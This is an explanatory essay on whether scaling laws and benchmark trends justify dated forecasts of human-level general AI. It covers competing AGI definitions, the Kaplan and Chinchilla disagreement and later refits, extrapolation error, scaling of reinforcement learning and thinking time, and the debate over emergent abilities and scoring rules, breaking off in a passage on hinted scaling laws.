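# Whether scaling laws and benchmark results support forecasts of human-level general AI

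## What the forecasts claim and the steps they rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as humans. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and whether present methods can produce it. Many forecasts still give dates, and many of those rely on extrapolation. The forecaster takes a quantity that has moved steadily for years, such as the computing power that goes into the largest models or those models' test scores, and extends the trend until it reaches a level that stands for human ability. How much this can show about AGI depends on several steps of reasoning between the trend and the conclusion.

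The term "artificial general intelligence" predates the scaling curves. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could do nearly any job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

### Training and testing a language model

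Most of the trend lines describe language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the main stage of training, developers run a huge body of text through the network, which outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text (a word or part of one). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. Over trillions of pieces, the network picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, because these help it predict the text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers.

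Loss is the model's average error at this guessing, and lower is better. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that piece, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Averaging over a large body of unfamiliar text gives one number for the whole model, which is easy to plot.

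Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to experts' estimates reported by Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A freshly pre-trained model does little more than continue text. Developers make it useful through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good one. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can then turn the model into an agent by adding software that lets it use tools and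 carry out plans.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly in 2020 and that several models exceeded 86% by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. A benchmark with scores this high is close to saturation, the point at which its results no longer separate the models. Saturation makes forecasting harder, because a curve that flattens near 100% may only mean that the test has run out of hard questions.

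### What counts as AGI

Forecasters have picked quite different targets. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". That leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans". It would be hard to test anything against that definition.

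The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The core wording dates from the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so the target has stayed the same from one round to the next.

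The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) uses as its milestone an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For its forecasting model, the group defines this concretely as an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

Another target comes from psychologists' tests of human ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, following a long-established theory of human intelligence, and give each domain a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a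 system could reach 90% while unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a system on ten mental faculties without calculating a total. For each faculty, they would report what share of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the system outperforms.

These targets differ in too many ways to be ranked from easy to hard. The surveys' target covers every task, which on a plain reading includes plumbing and surgery, and the machine must also be cheaper than the worker. The top-expert target requires more skill but covers only cognitive work. The psychometric target requires only the level of an educated adult, but across the whole profile of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that one missing ability is therefore enough to fail it, and that the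 models tested in 2025 had uneven profiles.

Sarma and colleagues rank the top-expert target above high-level machine intelligence. This ranking works because they quote a milder definition of the latter, from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Two forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence" may therefore refer to different things.

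### Ability, deployment and transformation

Even forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can give dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with the defined ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

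The time between the events is uncertain. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory around one. The same level of AI ability can also lead to different social results. Two scenarios in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* both assume that AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In one, labour markets adapt and the economy booms, with people still involved in most tasks. In the other, AI displaces workers on a large scale and most of the profits go abroad.

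Some definitions of AGI include its later economic effects. *AGI*, a short overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists proposals that would recognise AGI by $100 billion in profits or by 10% growth in world output. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can also earn billions. The objection seems right, because profits depend on prices and competition as well as on what the machine can do.

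The survey by Grace and colleagues shows how easily people mix these events up. Besides high-level machine intelligence, it asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and since occupations consist of tasks, the answers should have been close. The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one explanation they offer is that respondents thought of adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues made that very mistake, writing that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. (Language models drafted most of their text, under the direction of human researchers who checked it.)

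Trends in loss and benchmark scores are most directly relevant to when human-level general AI might first exist. Forecasts of its deployment, or of the transformation it might cause, also need assumptions about firms, regulators and customers that scaling curves don't provide.

### From a trend line to a date

Written out in full, the inference from scaling and benchmarks to a date for AGI has five links:

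1. Training compute and data keep growing.
2. As they grow, loss keeps falling.
3. Models with lower loss do better on tasks that people care about.
4. Better scores on those tasks reflect greater general ability.
5. The curve reaches a human level at a time that someone can work out in advance.

The evidence on compute and data is mostly records of past training runs, company spending, and the supply of chips and electricity. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, compute grows about ten-million-fold in a decade. Such growth eventually runs into limits, and the supply of text may be one. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers will have used up the stock of high-quality public text written by humans. AI-generated text may or may not fill the gap.

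The evidence for falling loss comes from controlled experiments. Researchers train families of models that differ in size, data and compute, measure the loss of each, and fit a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. This is the most exact evidence for any step in the forecasts, but hardly anyone cares about loss for its own sake.

People care about downstream performance, meaning scores on useful tasks. To connect it with loss, researchers compare models of different scale on the same benchmarks. The connection is fairly loose, partly because some abilities seem absent in smaller models and present in larger ones (emergent abilities), and partly because of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is answering. Pre-training loss measures neither,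 so a forecast based only on loss would have missed much of this progress.

The evidence on whether higher scores mean greater general ability comes from studies of the tests themselves and from field studies of AI at work. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient for evaluating cognitive abilities reliably. They find large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking) and social cognition, and many good benchmarks are public, so the answers may have been in the training data. The Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often look more useful in tests before release than they are in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues add that strength in one area can hide weakness in another. For example, a model that rereads an entire codebase for each request can appear to remember it.

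To predict when human-level AI will arrive, forecasters have to choose a threshold on the curve and guess the curve's future shape. The evidence for this step is more mixed. It includes forecasting models and their track record, expert judgement, theoretical arguments about what present methods can learn, the history of how often new methods brought sudden jumps, and reports from inside AI companies. The curve steepens if AI speeds up AI research and flattens if chips, money or power run short. AI Futures acknowledges that setting the threshold involves a lot of guesswork. It extrapolates the length of programming task that AI can complete, then has to guess what length would correspond to an AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff.

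Not every forecast uses all five links. AI Futures goes from computing inputs to task performance without using loss as an intermediate step. Decades ago, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil predicted dates almost directly from hardware, by comparing the speed of computers with estimates of how many operations the brain performs. Forecasts that use fewer links avoid some of the weak evidence, but they still have to assume that their chosen measure tracks general ability and that their chosen threshold is the right one.

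Someone who finds each step of the argument quite plausible may be surprised by how unlikely it is that all of them hold. If they give each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The probability of AGI is different from that figure, because AGI could arrive by some route that no trend line captures, or sooner than the trend implies.

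### Three broad views

Some people think that more compute and steady improvement of present methods will be enough to reach AGI. They accept all five links and disagree mainly about when it will arrive.

Others expect the curves to continue but think AGI also needs new ideas, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience after training ends. They think the date depends on when somebody finds those ideas, which the curves do not show.

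Still others hold that loss and benchmark scores track something other than general intelligence, so even a perfect score on every existing benchmark would not be evidence about AGI.

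## Scaling laws: how training error falls with compute, data and model size

Training a very large language model costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once, so researchers first fit a scaling law to many small models and use it to predict the large model's loss. They mainly control model size and the amount of data. Model size (N) is the number of parameters, which are the weights and other numbers that training adjusts. Data (D) is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model sees. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, because for each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations.

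### How to split a budget between size and data

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made scaling laws famous. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as a shortage of one of the others did not limit performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

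Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of the networks, making some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide. The loss barely changed as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. This appealed to forecasters because, if design details hardly matter and scale does, progress depends on quantities that people can budget for. The trend showed no sign of flattening at the top of the range, though Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

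"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. This advice helped set the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because models that were too small could not represent the patterns in the text and models that were too large used up the budget before training on enough text. For each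 tenfold increase in compute, the best model size and the amount of training data each grew by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice on the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher in every category they measured and did better on most benchmarks. This counts as a success for extrapolation, since Chinchilla's compute was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. But it was only one success. They had just two comparable runs at that scale and none between it and the nine budgets, and Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm than Gopher.

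The reason for the disagreement was rather mundane. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the weights is. Developers normally lower it as training proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with over 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 set-up and corrected it step by step, watching the exponent that relates the best model size to compute:

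- In the reproduced set-up, the exponent was about 0.85.
- Counting the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, brought it to 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of training that had been far too long for the small models, brought it to 0.60.
- Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run brought it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to between 0.50 and 0.52, close to the 2022 result. The learning rate did not even need to fall during these runs.

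*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through simulation. It generates data from the 2022 formula and analyses them using the 2020 model sizes and method of counting parameters. The resulting exponent is close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues published.

Forecasters should worry that the wrong scaling law fit the data so well. In the uncorrected set-up, a straight line explained more than 99.7% of the variation in the best model size. The last layer, which was missing from the compute count, made up about 90% of the compute for the smallest models, falling smoothly to about 10% for the larger ones. An error like that changes the line's slope without scattering the points, so checking how well the line fits won't reveal it.

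### The loss formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

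The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute. The size penalty then falls to 0.038 and the data penalty to 0.086, for a loss of about 1.81.

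A hundredfold increase in compute has therefore halved the part of the loss that training can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The total loss fell from 1.94 to 1.81, which means that the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next rose from about 14% to about 16% (a geometric average). It would be 18% if training removed all of that part of the loss.

The constants were slightly wrong. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading off the position and colour of each dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

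| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2085.4 | 0.37 |

Part of the difference came from rounding. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. A larger part came from the fitting program, which stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also made the reported error range implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

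The corrected formula supports the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The forecasts changed more, even though both versions of the formula come from the same experiments. With the corrected constants, the two models in the worked example have predicted losses of 1.97 and 1.89, and the floor for a model of any size is 1.82. The original formula predicted a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, which is slightly below the corrected floor, but the difference is within the floor's standard error of 0.03.

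### How errors grow with distance

Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that the uncertainty from a fitted exponent grows with the number of tenfold steps between the largest run in the data and the run in the forecast. If an exponent is off by 0.02, the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for both α and β, the predicted penalty is off by about 5% one tenfold step beyond the data and about 32% six steps beyond it.

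Error in the estimated floor matters more as models grow. The penalties shrink until the floor makes up nearly all of the loss, but the error in the floor stays the same size. In the corrected version of the worked example, the larger model's loss is only 0.07 above the floor, and the standard error of the floor is almost half of that. Zhao and Ren also note that the errors in the floor and the rate of decline are linked. A fit with a lower floor and a slower decline can pass through the same points, which is roughly how the original and corrected constants differ.

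A small error in the predicted loss can matter because the curve is so flat that a slightly different loss corresponds to a very different amount of compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this on four sets of training runs from earlier studies. They fitted the formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most pessimistic curve implied 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic to reach the same loss. Poor fitting explains some of this gap, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But better fitting does not always remove the gap. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

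If compute grows fivefold a year, in line with the growth that Sarma and colleagues report, a factor of 14 corresponds to about 1.6 years of growth and a factor of 146 to about 3.1 years. Growing 300-fold takes about three and a half years. In the worst of the four cases, the uncertainty about when a model would reach a given loss was therefore nearly as long as the forecast, even if the formula is exactly right and compute keeps growing at this rate.

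The formula may also stop applying. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend at the top of their range, so projections from small models differed from projections from larger ones. Their formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that models are often trained on the same text several times, which calls for a different formula. This will matter more if fresh text runs short.

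### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so researchers fit separate curves for these, using a task score instead of loss.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to study reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A success rate cannot go above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

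R(C) = R_start + (R_max − R_start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training. R_start is its starting value, and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters. The fitted curve closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

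Different training recipes had different ceilings. Doing the arithmetic in the network's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a large gain for such a small change. Some methods that led at small budgets had lower ceilings and fell behind at large ones. A forecaster using a different recipe would therefore have predicted a different limit, even with the same model and data.

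It is also hard to tell early in a training run whether performance will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale) to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both fitted almost perfectly, but their predictions diverge as compute grows because the straight line has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model also trained on programming levelled off on several tests, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics remained accurate in both cases, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. AGI forecasts require extrapolating over far more than a doubling of compute.

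The slope of a scaling curve matters as much as its shape. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published of its first reasoning model, o1, and its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Using 100 times more computation to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At the slope for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training, and OpenAI's training curve for the next model, o3, was roughly consistent with this.

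Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because developers had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once developers spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold, and concluded that a second millionfold increase was not feasible. By his rough estimate, that second increase would bring about as much improvement as moving from one GPT generation to the next.

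Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, so Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on an unlabelled scale. The slope also depends on the training recipe. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had a slope more than twice as steep as a common older one, though these experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. The objection to the figure of 10,000 seems fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to extrapolate, because a slope that changes with each new recipe is a poor basis for predicting results several recipes later.

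### Thinking time

Performance improves more steeply with extra computation while the model is answering, but this adds to the cost of every answer. According to Ord, turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model added only about 1% to the cost of training, but the long chains of reasoning could make each answer about 30 times as expensive.

Longer reasoning also stops helping at some point. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, measures how much models gain from each increase in their thinking setting. Moving from low to medium helped with every kind of task, especially spatial and intuitive problems, but moving from high to the top setting made no measurable difference for GPT-5.4 Pro. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines cases in which longer reasoning makes answers worse. An answer of 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as one of 500, so a small gain may not be worth the extra cost.

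However, Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's.

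Better methods and cheaper hardware produced that saving, and no scaling law predicted it. A scaling law describes the effect of more compute when the method is fixed, but developers keep changing the method. An AGI forecast based only on the curves may therefore be too pessimistic, because better methods achieve better results with the same compute. But a forecaster who assumes methods will keep improving is extrapolating the pace of human (and now machine) invention, and controlled scaling experiments provide no evidence about that pace.

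### A separate curve for each method

Within one family of models, the regularity in loss is among the best-established findings in machine learning. Several groups have found it independently, it holds over many orders of magnitude, and developers rely on it when planning very expensive training runs. But the finding is empirical, and nobody has derived it from a general theory that would guarantee it continues at larger scales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a scaling law as a local model of a particular set of experiments. Zhao and Ren add that changing the data or the training procedure can alter both the slope of the curve and its floor.

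Researchers have to run new experiments to find the scaling curves of a new kind of model. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits new curves for diffusion language models, which work differently from standard models that write one token after another, and uses the standard model's curve only as a reference. Kaplan and colleagues could not have found the new curves in their own data, however many transformers they had trained. Existing data also cannot provide the curves for a method that nobody has invented yet, so we cannot use scaling laws to predict whether such a method would reach AGI sooner, or whether AGI needs one.

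The formula also contains nothing that corresponds to a human level. The floor describes how unpredictable the text is, and its value depends on the text researchers used and how they split it into tokens. The loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are either obvious or impossible to guess. Only a few test whether the model has followed a proof or noticed a mistake in a plan. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 could come with a large improvement on those few tokens or almost none, so researchers have to test the model on the tasks themselves to find out.

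## Predicting task performance from scale, and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that many forecasters misread the scaling laws. In a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, and that new abilities follow no such law. Larger models have gained abilities so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no regularity that would justify confidence that this will continue. They think there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

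They concede in a footnote that new abilities would be predictable if researchers could find a score that changes smoothly with scale, though finding one is hard, especially for tasks that combine several skills. Much of the research on task performance is a search for such a score.

### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) documented emergent abilities by plotting published test results against training compute. Many of the curves stay near chance and then rise sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about five times as much. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute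 did far better. Jason Wei later listed more than a hundred such abilities in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

Forecasters who extended the flat stretch would have wrongly predicted that larger models would keep failing. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance with about eight times the compute and without the proposed redesign. This is only one case, and performance on other tasks may stay flat. But people who think AGI needs new ideas should be careful about citing a task that current models fail completely.

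The amount of compute at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can let smaller models gain the same ability. Some sudden improvements also come from a change in how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

### All-or-nothing scoring

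Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that loss falls smoothly as models grow. The probability that a model gets a single token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. But if an answer has n tokens and earns credit only when every one of them is right, the chance of success is roughly that probability multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. (This assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors admit isn't true but consider close enough.)

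The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. For a task of 30 steps that all have to be right, the results are:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 97% |

When per-step accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, a score that gives credit for each correct step would rise by nine points, while the all-or-nothing score rises by 70. Test size also matters. At a per-step accuracy of 0.80, the model succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so a 100-question test would probably record a score of zero.

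Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them, and the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact-match scoring.

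They also examined the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. For the LaMDA models, switching from the multiple-choice grade to a score that takes account of the probabilities made the jumps disappear. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image models, where nobody had reported any, just by using harsher scoring rules.

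### What the scoring explanation leaves open

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported these findings under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond the evidence. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that some curves look smooth in hindsight, using existing models. They say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. As the computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024), their paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

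The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters in practice. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is not much use even though it is close. A single error can likewise stop a program from running or invalidate a proof. An employer who wants to hand over a 30-step job will care that the success rate jumped from 4% to 74%, even if the accuracy of each step improved smoothly.

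Wei also disputes that a smooth score always exists. On a test of transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a sharp kink. On some other tasks, scores that gave partial credit jumped at the same model size as exact-match scores. Where a smooth score did exist, nobody had yet used it to predict a jump. In the 2022 study, the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved steadily while the scores stayed near chance, but Wei and colleagues could not use this to predict when the scores would start to rise.

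In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergence to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. A coach who measures the height can therefore predict success. Barak worries that we don't know how to break many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, into simpler parts until someone has solved them. We would then lack a gradual measure, like the height of the jump, for predicting success.

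A forecaster who knows the steps in a task still has to predict the model's accuracy on them very precisely. Suppose a task requires 30 correct steps, and the forecast for a future model is 97% accuracy per step, give or take two points. Even a forecast this good allows a success rate anywhere from 21% to 74%. Tasks with more steps need a still more precise forecast to give a useful answer.

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Both accept that loss often improves before the test score does, and that a flat score can hide progress. Forecasters still need experiments to find out whether anyone can use this hidden progress to predict the test score.

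### Why multiple-choice tests are hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions need only one answer, so errors compounding over many steps don't explain why their scores are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies another reason by tracing each step of the calculation of test scores for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

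On a multiple-choice question, a language model gives each option's text a probability, out of everything it could write. The tester marks the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability of the options offered, so the result depends on the wrong options too. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most probable wrong answer 0.15. If a larger model gives them 0.25 and 0.30, it gets the question wrong even though it predicts the right answer better than the smaller model did.

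On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the right answer's probability was measured against those of the other options, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of the questions, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened it further. Scoring the probabilities directly instead helped little, because that score also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 result, since a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

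### Predicting scores from smaller models

Despite these difficulties, researchers have predicted some scores quite well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The average score followed a smooth curve, although scores on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

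Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, then carried out a much larger study. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Most researchers had predicted scores in two stages, from compute to loss and from loss to the score. Krajewski and colleagues skipped the loss and fitted a formula directly:

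−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve that levels off as it approaches 100%. It has the same form as the equation that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived for answers in which every token has to be right. But Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fit the data, and they have no theory of why it works.

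They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In a separate comparison, the two-stage method had an average error of over 4 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula, because mistakes in predicting the loss carried over into the predicted score.

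These are good predictions, but Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Forecasters therefore can't use the method to predict when scores near chance will start to rise, which is the hardest part of the problem. The method also covers only pre-training.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled the flat part of the curve. Their idea is to make a hard test easier by a controlled amount, so that small models get some answers right. They tried three kinds of hint:

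- Showing the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Showing it the whole solution with a random selection of words hidden.
- Letting a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token.

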